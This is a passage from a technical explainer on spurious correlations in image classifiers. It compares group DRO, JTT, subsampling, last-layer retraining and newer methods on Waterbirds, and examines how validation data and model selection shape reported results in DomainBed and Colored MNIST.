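which is 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the watermark. A clue that points to the right label adds its weight to the score, one that points to the wrong label subtracts it, and a randomized clue has a weight of zero. The prediction is right if the total is positive. The table shows the totals if the bird itself has a weight of 2, a figure chosen for illustration.

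| Test picture | Nothing randomized | Watermark randomized | Background randomized | Both randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 1.25 | −0.94 | 4.20 | 2.00 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2.75 | 4.94 | −0.20 | 2.00 |
| Both mislead | −3.14 | −0.94 | −0.20 | 2.00 |

When only the background is misleading, the watermark keeps the prediction correct, and randomizing the watermark removes that help. Even so, the worst total in each column rises with each clue that Alavi's procedure randomizes, from −3.14 with neither randomized to 2.00 with both.

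The networks showed the same pattern, with smaller losses. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomized, to 85.8% with the watermark randomized, and to 98.2% with both randomized. Standard Waterbirds has group labels for only one clue, so researchers could not tell from its four group scores that a method had shifted a network's reliance from the background to something else.

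## What raises accuracy on the hardest Waterbirds groups?

Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land, so classifying them correctly does little to reduce the average loss that ERM minimizes. Most methods that improve accuracy on this group give these pictures more influence, either throughout training or only in the network's last layer. Published worst-group accuracy has risen from about 60% to well over 90%. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the methods, because ERM scores differ by more than 20 points between papers and nearly all the networks had already been trained on other photographs of birds.

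### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues were studying when they built Waterbirds, replaces the average loss over all pictures with the average loss of the worst group:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \, \max_{g} \, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$. Training requires a group label for every picture, but the finished model takes only the picture as input.

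An earlier algorithm for this objective picked out the group with the highest loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the four weights adding up to 1, and shifts the weights gradually:

1. Draw a training picture and compute the loss $\ell$ on it.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the four weights so that they again add up to 1.
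3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this picture, with the size of the adjustment proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose all four weights start at 25%, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the loss stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other groups. After ten updates for each group, waterbirds on land have 69% of the weight. In real training, their loss would fall as the network improved on them, and the weight would start to shift to whichever group then had the highest loss.

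### Why a perfect fit leaves little to do

Sagawa and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, until it classified every training picture correctly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst one, so the model is almost optimal for both ERM and group DRO, even if it merely memorized the 56 waterbirds on land. ERM's worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, given in the previous section, comes from this experiment.

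In the paper's own table, group DRO scores 76.9% on the worst Waterbirds group under these conditions, almost 17 points more than ERM, although the paper reports that it brought no improvement. That claim does hold for the celebrity photographs, where both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. Sampling error in the test set is much too small to explain the difference on Waterbirds. One possible reason is that the group weights influence which features the network learns before it fits the training data perfectly.

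The researchers made the usual penalty on large parameters 10,000 times stronger to prevent the model from fitting the training data perfectly. In a separate experiment, they kept the usual penalty and stopped training early. The table shows worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

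When a network cannot fit every training image, ERM fits the small groups worst because their errors add least to the average loss. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly even in training, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Average test accuracy was between 93% and 98% in all six cases, so it did not reveal these differences.

The smallest group was still harder to generalize from. Under the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a handicap to each group's loss before comparing the groups:

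$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

With $C=2$, which worked best on the validation data, the handicap is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Training then treats the smallest group as if its loss were higher than measured. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Doubling the handicap overcompensated and reduced accuracy on landbirds on land.

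A simpler alternative is upweighting, which samples all four groups equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM and group DRO after tuning the penalty and training length for all three. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with upweighting and 91.4% with group DRO. So most of the improvement came from balancing the groups. Group DRO added a further 3.4 points, about twice the standard error of the difference if the two scores are treated as independent.

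In theory, fixed weights can match group DRO when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has no separate valleys where training can settle, but a neural network's loss is not convex. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two training examples. The best compromise has a loss of at most 0.6 on either example, but minimizing the weighted loss under any fixed weights gives a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of them. Upweighting failed on one of their other tasks, judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%.

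### Finding the exceptions from a model's mistakes

Labelling the background of every training picture is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using the errors of an ordinary model. Its method, JTT, first trains a network with ERM for a limited time and collects the training pictures that network misclassifies, called the error set. It then trains a second network from scratch, showing it each picture in the error set many times per pass through the data and every other picture once. JTT still needs group labels for the validation pictures to choose its settings.

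On Waterbirds, a first stage of 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well. If the first network trains for much longer, it can memorize the exceptions, and the error set then no longer contains them.

JTT achieved a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ERM. The difference comes from JTT's error set. The counts below are approximations calculated from percentages in the paper.

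| Group | Training pictures | In the error set | ERM test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 72.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 135 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 99.3% |

The first network missed most of the waterbirds on land, as intended. But just over half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because waterbirds are rare overall. Removing these pictures from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%.

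JTT therefore reduces two imbalances. If the second network trains on the error set 20 times per pass, for example, waterbirds make up 48% of its training pictures instead of 23%, and the background matches the label in 74% of them instead of 95%. The particular pictures in the error set hardly matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random picture from the same group, accuracy fell by less than a point.

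Keeping the error set fixed seems important. An older method, CVaR DRO, also concentrates on the pictures with the highest loss, but it keeps updating the selection during training and reached only 75.9% accuracy. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of its selection at different times, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's error set every 10 passes, its accuracy dropped to 77.1%, but updating it every 50 passes did no harm. They say they do not yet understand why this matters so much.

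### Discarding most of the training set

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared these methods with much simpler ones. One of the simpler methods, subsampling, cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 pictures per group, or 224 in total, and discards more than 95% of the training set. In the remaining pictures, the background is not correlated with the label.

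| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 ± 1.0% |
| JTT | no | 85.6 ± 0.2% |
| Sampling both classes equally often | no | 86.1 ± 0.7% |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 ± 3.4% |
| Sampling all groups equally often | yes | 87.6 ± 1.6% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | yes | 89.1 ± 1.1% |

Subsampling has the highest average, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference on Waterbirds among the three methods that use group labels, or among those that do not. The more complicated methods showed no advantage there.

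An artificial example in the same paper suggests why discarding pictures can work as well as repeating the rare ones. The data have a core feature, a spurious feature on a scale four times larger, and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the spurious feature to classify the common examples and the noise to memorize the rare ones. Sampling the groups at equal rates solved the problem at first, but worst-group accuracy fell with longer training. With subsampling, the spurious feature no longer predicted the label, so the model relied on the core feature.

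The most surprising figure in the table is the 85.5% for ERM. It makes the other methods look much less impressive than they do in their original papers:

| Method | Paper | ERM in the same paper | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 points |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 points |
| JTT | Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | 14.1 points |
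| JTT | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | 0.1 points |

JTT scores about the same in both papers that tested it, and group DRO differs by about four points, so the disagreement is mainly about ERM. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, penalty and batch size for each method, including batches of only two images. Sagawa and colleagues tuned fewer settings. The wider search is probably the main reason Idrissi and colleagues' ERM baseline is stronger, although the papers don't isolate its effect. A gain over ERM is weak evidence for a new method unless the researchers tuned ERM just as carefully.

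### Retraining only the last layer

In a network like ResNet-50, all the layers but the last turn the picture into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the last layer adds these up with different weights to choose a label. If ERM fails on waterbirds on land, either the features describe the bird poorly or the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by training networks with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds. They measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures and on test pictures with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey.

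| Training pictures | Ordinary test | Grey test |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks recognized birds on a grey background almost equally well, whichever version they were trained on. Even the one that had never seen a bird on the wrong background scored 94.0%. So the networks had learned features that describe the bird, and they made errors on ordinary pictures because the background outweighed those features. A network's score for a picture was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in Alavi's simplified model from the previous section.

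Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the features of an ERM network but replaces the last layer with a new one trained on equal numbers of pictures from every group. On Waterbirds these pictures come from the validation set, which has 133 in each of its two smallest groups, so the balanced set has 532. Because there are more features than pictures, DFR uses a penalty that sets the weights of many features to zero, and it averages the results of ten random selections.

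DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, but the comparison is not quite fair, because DFR trains on validation pictures that group DRO uses only for choosing settings. Those pictures include 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set has. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labelled pictures should use them to improve the model.

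A fairer test is to retrain the last layer of both kinds of network on the same pictures. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, did this:

| Network | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Before retraining, group DRO was almost 22 points ahead of ERM, and afterwards it was about one point behind. Its advantage had evidently come from a better last layer, not better bird features, and DFR can produce such a layer for an ERM network in a short extra step.

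### How much comes from pretraining

The features a network uses to classify Waterbirds pictures may come entirely from its earlier training. Researchers usually start with a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which include dozens of kinds of birds, and then train it further on Waterbirds. To measure how much each stage contributes, Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer on a balanced set of pictures in every case. ConvNext Large is a newer, larger network, and ImageNet-22k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes.

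| Network | Pretraining | Features trained on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | yes | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | no | 88.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | yes | 92.9% |
| ConvNext Large | ImageNet-22k | no | 94.0% |
| ConvNext Large | ImageNet-22k | yes | 94.3% |
| ConvNext Large | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | yes | 97.2% |

For ResNet-50, pretraining raised accuracy on the hardest groups by about 37 points, and training the features on Waterbirds raised it by about 5. For ConvNext Large pretrained only on ImageNet-22k, training the features on Waterbirds made almost no difference. Izmailov and colleagues find this unsurprising because many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k. They conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

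The grey-background experiment therefore shows that ERM training on Waterbirds mostly preserves bird features the network already had from pretraining, even when the background always matches the label. Without pretraining, the same kind of network learns rather poor bird features from only 4,795 pictures.

Other data do show that ERM can learn core features from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pairs of stacked images. The top image, an MNIST 0 or 1, was the spurious feature, and the bottom image, a harder one such as a coat or a dress, was the core feature. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining its last layer on balanced data still gave high accuracy when the bottom image was a piece of clothing or another digit, but not when it was a car or a truck. Retraining also came close to the best possible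 accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST, even where the original network had scored 0% on the worst group. So ERM often learns the core feature even while relying on the spurious one, but it can fail to when the core feature is difficult.

Pretraining without labels also helps. Izmailov and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 with three methods that use ImageNet images without their labels. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was between 85% and 89%, compared with 94% when they used ordinary pretraining. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on many photographs, and less of it from the bird labels.

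A model that identified every bird correctly would probably score below the 97.2% in the last row. As the previous section explained, about 43 of the 642 test pictures labelled as waterbirds on land seem to show meadowlarks and other landbirds. A model with 97.2% accuracy on that group makes at most 18 errors, so it must classify at least 25 of these landbirds as waterbirds. The last layer could have learned to do this from the validation labels, which contain the same mistake.

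### Methods from 2026

Recent methods mostly change the training pictures and leave ERM as it is. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) train a small detector to separate birds from backgrounds, using 287 pictures with the patches containing the bird marked by hand. They then run the detector on the whole training set, and a second network fills the hole each bird leaves in its background. During training, they paste the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

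The tests used the full training set, and then the same set without the 240 pictures in which bird and background don't match. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Full training set | Without the 240 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier background editing, with exact bird outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
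| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and DFR need exceptions to learn from, and without them both did worse than ERM. DFR's 15.1% does not contradict the finding that networks trained without exceptions still recognize birds. The features may well be good, but the new last layer has no pictures to show it that the background can mislead. (Group DRO's 82.2% on the full set is low partly, perhaps, because Roder and Schweighofer stopped training at the best average validation accuracy and not the best worst-group accuracy.)

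Background swapping does about as well as Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM network, which scored 91.9% after training on a version of Waterbirds without the correlation, so it removes most of the correlation's effect. But Waterbirds suits the method especially well, because its makers created the correlation by cutting and pasting, and the method undoes it the same way. The developer also has to know in advance that the misleading clue is in the background. Swapping backgrounds would not remove a clue on the object itself, such as the colour of a digit.

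Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, look for a small set of training pictures on which ERM works well. They first train a network with increasing weight on the pictures it already classifies easily, which pushes it to rely on the background. A second network learns what the first fails to capture. A picture's average loss over training measures how hard its background is to learn in the first network, and how hard its bird is to learn in the second. The method first selects pictures with misleading backgrounds, then fills the remaining places from the rest according to how hard the bird is to learn.

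ERM with the two classes weighted equally scored 91.9% on the worst group after training on the chosen 10% of pictures, compared with 81.2% after training on all of them. A random 10% gave 62.2%, and a random 10% with equal groups gave 92.7%. The method uses no group labels, yet it scored within a point of the selection that does. But average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

Choosing varied pictures is less effective. In *Mind the Tail*, Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) break each picture down into visual concepts, such as a colour, a texture or an object, and favour pictures that contain concepts the selection still lacks. Selecting 10% of the Waterbirds training set this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 52.3% for a random selection. Selecting 30% gave 77.9%, slightly below the 80.1% from training on the full set.

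A likely reason is that the exceptions in Waterbirds do not contain rare concepts. Ducks and forests are each common in the training set, and only the combination is rare. A method that counts concepts one at a time is not especially likely to select a duck in a forest, while Fazla and Hashemi's method searches for pictures whose background conflicts with the label. The aims differ too, since Zhang and colleagues designed their method for general use, including on datasets with no deliberate spurious correlation.

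### Models that never saw the correlation

Researchers can test vision-language models on Waterbirds without training them on it, which is called zero-shot classification. Roder and Schweighofer tested three large pretrained models this way to find out whether they are also biased towards the background. CLIP matches pictures with descriptions, SAM 3 finds objects that a user names, and Qwen3-VL-Thinking generates written reasoning before its answer.

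| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM 3 | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 86.5% | 70.6% |

The averages here are plain test-set accuracies, without the usual reweighting. Even Qwen3-VL, which Roder and Schweighofer told to ignore the background, had a lower worst-group accuracy than an ERM-trained ResNet-50 (74.9%).

For a network trained on Waterbirds, a low worst-group score usually means that it has learned the 95% match between background and label. These three models never trained on that match. They may have learned a similar one elsewhere, since most photographs of ducks show them on water, but their low scores could also come from how the dataset labels birds. It counts a kingfisher as a landbird, for example. Trained networks learn the dataset's definition of a waterbird from thousands of labels, while a zero-shot model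 has only the word itself to go on. The dataset also labels the meadowlark a waterbird, so a model that correctly classifies one as a landbird is marked wrong.

A model could also have low worst-group accuracy without using the background at all, if it favoured one answer in uncertain cases. A model that defaulted to "landbird", for example, would do badly on waterbirds against both kinds of background. Qwen3-VL's two figures fit very different patterns. Its accuracy on the other test pictures averaged about 88% if its worst group was one of the two waterbird groups, or about 97% if it was one of the much larger landbird groups.

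Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, argue that Waterbirds does not challenge vision-language models in zero-shot use, because its makers designed it for classifiers trained on its own pictures. But Qwen3-VL's 70.6% shows that the dataset can still be difficult for such a model. Their argument is stronger when applied to what the score means, because the controlled correlation comes from the training set, which a zero-shot model never sees.

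One system looks for cues that a model already relies on. It asks GPT-4 which things often appear with an object, then uses an object detector to sort photographs by how clearly each of these cues is present. If a vision-language model recognizes the object more often when a cue is present, the model probably relies on that cue. Llama 3.2 recognized fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in 83% of photographs from unusual places such as warehouses. On a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 67.6% when the most influential cue for each object was missing.

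Telling the models about the misleading clue did not help much in these experiments, so Qwen3-VL may have used the background despite its instructions. A weakness of the method is that it compares different photographs, and a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden. Researchers could avoid this problem on Waterbirds by giving zero-shot models Alavi's test from the previous section, which shows the same bird on both kinds of background. The model's concept of a waterbird would stay the same, so any change in its answer would have to come from the background.

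## How much depends on the data used to tune the models?

Researchers usually train a network with several settings, such as different learning rates, penalty strengths and stopping times, and keep the model that scores best on validation data, which are examples held back from training. This step, called model selection, can decide the result on Colored MNIST. If the validation images have the same colour pattern as the training images, a colour rule scores 85% on them and a perfect shape rule scores 75%, so the selected model will rely on colour. If they have the test pattern, the colour rule scores 10%, which reveals that the model should ignore colour.

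*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that model selection is itself a learning problem because it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. The paper considers a training method incomplete until its inventors explain how to choose its settings. Many earlier papers did not explain this, so they may have used the test data to choose settings, and some apparent differences between methods may have been differences in tuning.

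### 45,900 networks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed, to compare methods on equal terms. Its first version had nine algorithms. Three were ERM, IRM and group DRO (with environments as the groups). Another four, CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN, make the features of different environments look alike. The other two were Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different environments, and MLDG, which trains a model to generalize from some training environments to others.

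The seven datasets were Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST and five collections of larger pictures. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings or other styles, VLCS combines four older photograph collections, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife-camera pictures from Beery and colleagues. The networks were tested on each environment in turn after training on the others.

For every algorithm and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so that their error bars would include luck in the search. This took 45,900 networks. They then compared three ways of choosing among the settings:

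1. Training-domain validation pools held-back images from the training environments and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a network without one of the training environments, scores it on that environment, and repeats this for each training environment. The settings with the best average are then used to train a final network on all of them.
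3. Test-domain validation, which they call an oracle, uses held-back images from the test environment. They allowed 20 queries per algorithm, one for each combination of settings, and no early stopping. Without some limit, a researcher could simply train on the test environment.

The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST for different colour flip rates in the test environment. Only the 90% column reproduces the original experiment.

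| Selection | Method | 10% | 20% | 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Training-domain | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

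With training-domain validation, all nine algorithms scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on the reversed colours, about what a pure colour rule would get. With the oracle, IRM scored 65.2%, close to its original result of 66.9%. Both methods selected from the same 20 training runs, so those runs included a network that mostly followed shape. Training-domain validation did not select it because it scored worse on images with the training colours.

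The oracle also raised ERM's score from 10% to 30%, with no change to the training objective. Comparing IRM tuned on the test environment with ERM tuned in the ordinary way would therefore show a 55-point gap, 20 points of which would come from the tuning.

Limiting the oracle to 20 queries does little to protect this dataset. Picking one model out of 20 conveys at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about the test environment, and a single bit, whether colour still predicts the label, is nearly all that is needed. Oracle selection can also pick a useless model, because a network that guesses scores 50% on the reversed colours, far above one that has learned the colour pattern. MMD's oracle score of 50.2% there may come from guessing.

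### Why leaving out an environment does not help

On Colored MNIST, leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation, even though it scores models on an environment they were not trained on, as the final test does. The next table shows how three simple rules would score on the left-out environments. The colour rule is whatever link between colour and label a network would learn from the one remaining environment.

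| Flip rate in the test | Flip rates in training | Colour rule | Perfect shape rule | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10%, 20% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| 20% | 10%, 90% | 10% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 20%, 90% | 15% | 75% | 50% |

In the first row, only the test environment reverses the colours. A colour rule learned from one training environment still works in the other, so rotating the training environments again favours networks that use colour. Rotation cannot reveal the reversal because neither training environment contains it.

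In the other two rows, the reversed environment is part of the training data, so networks trained on both environments together would learn shape. But scoring a combination of settings means training on one environment at a time, and within each environment colour predicts the label better than shape does. The network therefore learns colour and is then scored on data with the opposite pattern. IRM can't prevent this because it has no second environment to compare with the first.

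Settings under which a network learns almost nothing score about 50% and beat settings under which it learns colour. The network probably still learns little with those settings when it trains on both environments, which would explain why ERM and IRM ended up between 46% and 50% in cases where they could reach 72% or 73%. The drop is smaller on datasets with more environments. Across the other six datasets, ERM scored 2.4 points lower on PACS than it did with training-domain validation, and at most 1 point lower on the other five.

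### Ordinary training catches up

ERM with training-domain validation had a higher average than the best published method on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list earlier results.

| Dataset | Best published method | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

They credit a larger network (ResNet-50), strong random alterations of the training images, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training images. The same improvements might have helped the published methods too, so the table does not show that those methods are useless.

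Comparing algorithms under the same selection rule is more informative. Averaged over all seven datasets, no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% and the best algorithm, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. With the oracle, ERM averaged 68.9% and the best algorithm, MMD, averaged 69.4%.

IRM's oracle average of 69.2% was also slightly above ERM's, but only because IRM led by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST, which its inventors designed for the method. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

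Model selection also mattered much less on the five datasets with larger images. Switching from training-domain validation to the oracle changed ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points on Terra Incognita and by 1.4 points or less on the other four. The 55-point change for IRM on reversed colours is exceptional because, on Colored MNIST, the model that does best in the training environments is almost the worst in the test environment.

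### Is it legitimate to tune on the test environment?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject the oracle as a valid way to rank methods but defend it as an intermediate step in research. Inventors who do not yet know how to choose their method's settings can use it to check whether any settings lead to a good solution. They should say that they used test data, limit their access to it, and give competing methods the same access.

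Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, use oracle results to check that the penalties in their method are not so harsh that they rule out good models. IRM passes this check on Colored MNIST. It beat ERM by 35 points when both had the oracle, so access to test data cannot account for the difference. But the 65.2% is evidence of what IRM can reach with the oracle, and a developer without images from the test environment would have ended up with the model that scores 10.1%.

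Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that test data can also influence results less openly. Researchers might try many settings on the test environment, pick a promising range, and then run an official search within that range using only training data.

As a remedy, they propose testing each trained model on several environments, so that nobody can tune it to just one. They measured the gain from oracle selection on four sets of three test environments, taken from DomainNet and from NICO++, a collection of photographs in varied surroundings. The gain was 0.07 to 1.26 points when researchers could choose settings separately for each environment, and 35% to 79% smaller when they had to use the same settings for all three.

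This remedy would probably not work on Colored MNIST. A colour rule averages 50% accuracy across test environments with flip rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, while a shape rule averages 75%, so tuning on the test images would still favour the shape rule.

Salaudeen and Koyejo try to select a model without using test data or validation accuracy. Their method learns two sets of features, one meant to be stable across environments and one specific to each environment. If the method has separated them properly, the two sets should be independent once the label is known. So they choose the model whose two sets are least dependent on each other, measured on held-back training images. This follows the advice that a method should come with its own way of choosing settings.

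The chosen model scored 53.0% on reversed colours, compared with 10.0% for ERM. In the other two test environments it scored 54.7% and 60.1%, while ERM scored 71.8% and 72.8%. Salaudeen and Koyejo take the model's similar scores across environments as evidence that it uses information that holds in all of them. But guessing would also give similar scores everywhere, and 53% is only slightly better than that. Their rule seems better at rejecting models that rely on colour than at finding one that classifies well by shape.

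### The balanced validation set in Waterbirds

Waterbirds has the same problem, though less obviously, because its validation set has balanced backgrounds like the test set. Tuning on this validation set counts as using an oracle under DomainBed's definition, and the number of queries is not limited.

When Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds, they balanced the validation set so that they could compare methods using stable settings. They warned that developers might ordinarily split off part of the training data at random, which would make the validation set as skewed as the training set. They expected tuning for the worst group on skewed data to be harder and noisier.

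A skewed validation set of the same size would contain about 13 waterbirds on land instead of 133. Each mistake would then lower the measured accuracy on that group by almost 8 points. At a true accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 points.

Tuning may tolerate more noise than this suggests. When Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to a tenth of its size, leaving about 13 waterbirds on land, their method JTT still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 86.7% using the full set. With a twentieth of the set, accuracy fell to 76.0%. Noise does little harm as long as the good settings are far better than the bad ones.

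### Hidden use of group labels

Liu and colleagues also measured how much JTT and two similar methods depend on group labels for tuning, by tuning each method once for worst-group accuracy and once for average accuracy. LfF ("learning from failure") trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples that are hard for that network. The figures are worst-group test accuracies on Waterbirds.

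| Method | Tuned for the worst group | Tuned for the average |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% |

When tuned without group labels, all three methods did worse than the 72.6% that ERM reached when tuned with group labels. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker penalties, which allow a network to memorise the rare pictures.

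The practice has continued. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares a range of methods, some of which use no group labels in training, and selects the final model for each by worst-group accuracy. The paper discloses this and gives fairness as the reason. Using the same criterion makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how any of the methods would perform for a developer without group labels.

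### Selection without group labels

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, replace the missing labels with the predictions of a deliberately simple model. They take a pretrained network, leave its features unchanged, and train only a new last layer to separate waterbirds from landbirds. This model tends to rely on the background, so a waterbird that it calls a landbird is probably standing on land. To score a candidate model $f$, they sort the validation pictures by true label $y$ and simple-model prediction $b$, and take the lowest accuracy in any of the resulting sets $S_{y,b}$:

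$$\min_{y,b}\; \frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|} \sum_{i \in S_{y,b}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y\big]$$

This works only if the simple model makes mistakes. If it classified every picture correctly, the only sets left would be the two classes, and the score would no longer measure anything about backgrounds.

They use the same predictions in training to offset the link between background and label. The resulting network had a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds. A related method that used group labels only for model selection scored 90.5%, and group DRO, which also used them for training, scored 91.4%. Doing without group labels therefore appears to lower worst-group accuracy by four or five points, although the methods differ in other ways too.

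*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it tests the same method with and without group labels. The paper presents POTER, which reweights the training data using a small reference set. With group labels for building the reference set and selecting the model, POTER scored 90.9% on the worst Waterbirds group. Without them, it used the whole validation set as the reference and average validation accuracy for selection, and scored 89.3%.

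Tuning by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by less than 2 points for POTER and by 24 for JTT. The methods differ, but the two papers probably also calculated the average differently. Liu and colleagues report an average test accuracy of 97.3% for ERM, which fits the usual practice of weighting each group by its share of the training data. If they weighted the validation average in the same way, they were in effect tuning on data as skewed as the training set.

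The next table compares a rule that uses only the background with a model that ignores the background and classifies 90% of each group correctly.

| Selection score | Background rule | Bird model |
|---|---|---|
| Average, skewed validation data | 95% | 90% |
| Lower of the two class accuracies, skewed | 95% | 90% |
| Average, balanced validation data | 50% | 90% |
| Lower of the two class accuracies, balanced | 50% | 90% |
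| Worst group, either kind of data | 0% | 90% |

When the validation set is balanced, the plain average is enough to identify the better model. POTER's small loss shows that group labels then add little, though the paper limits its claim to validation data that are representative of the test data. Balancing the set, however, required knowing about the backgrounds.

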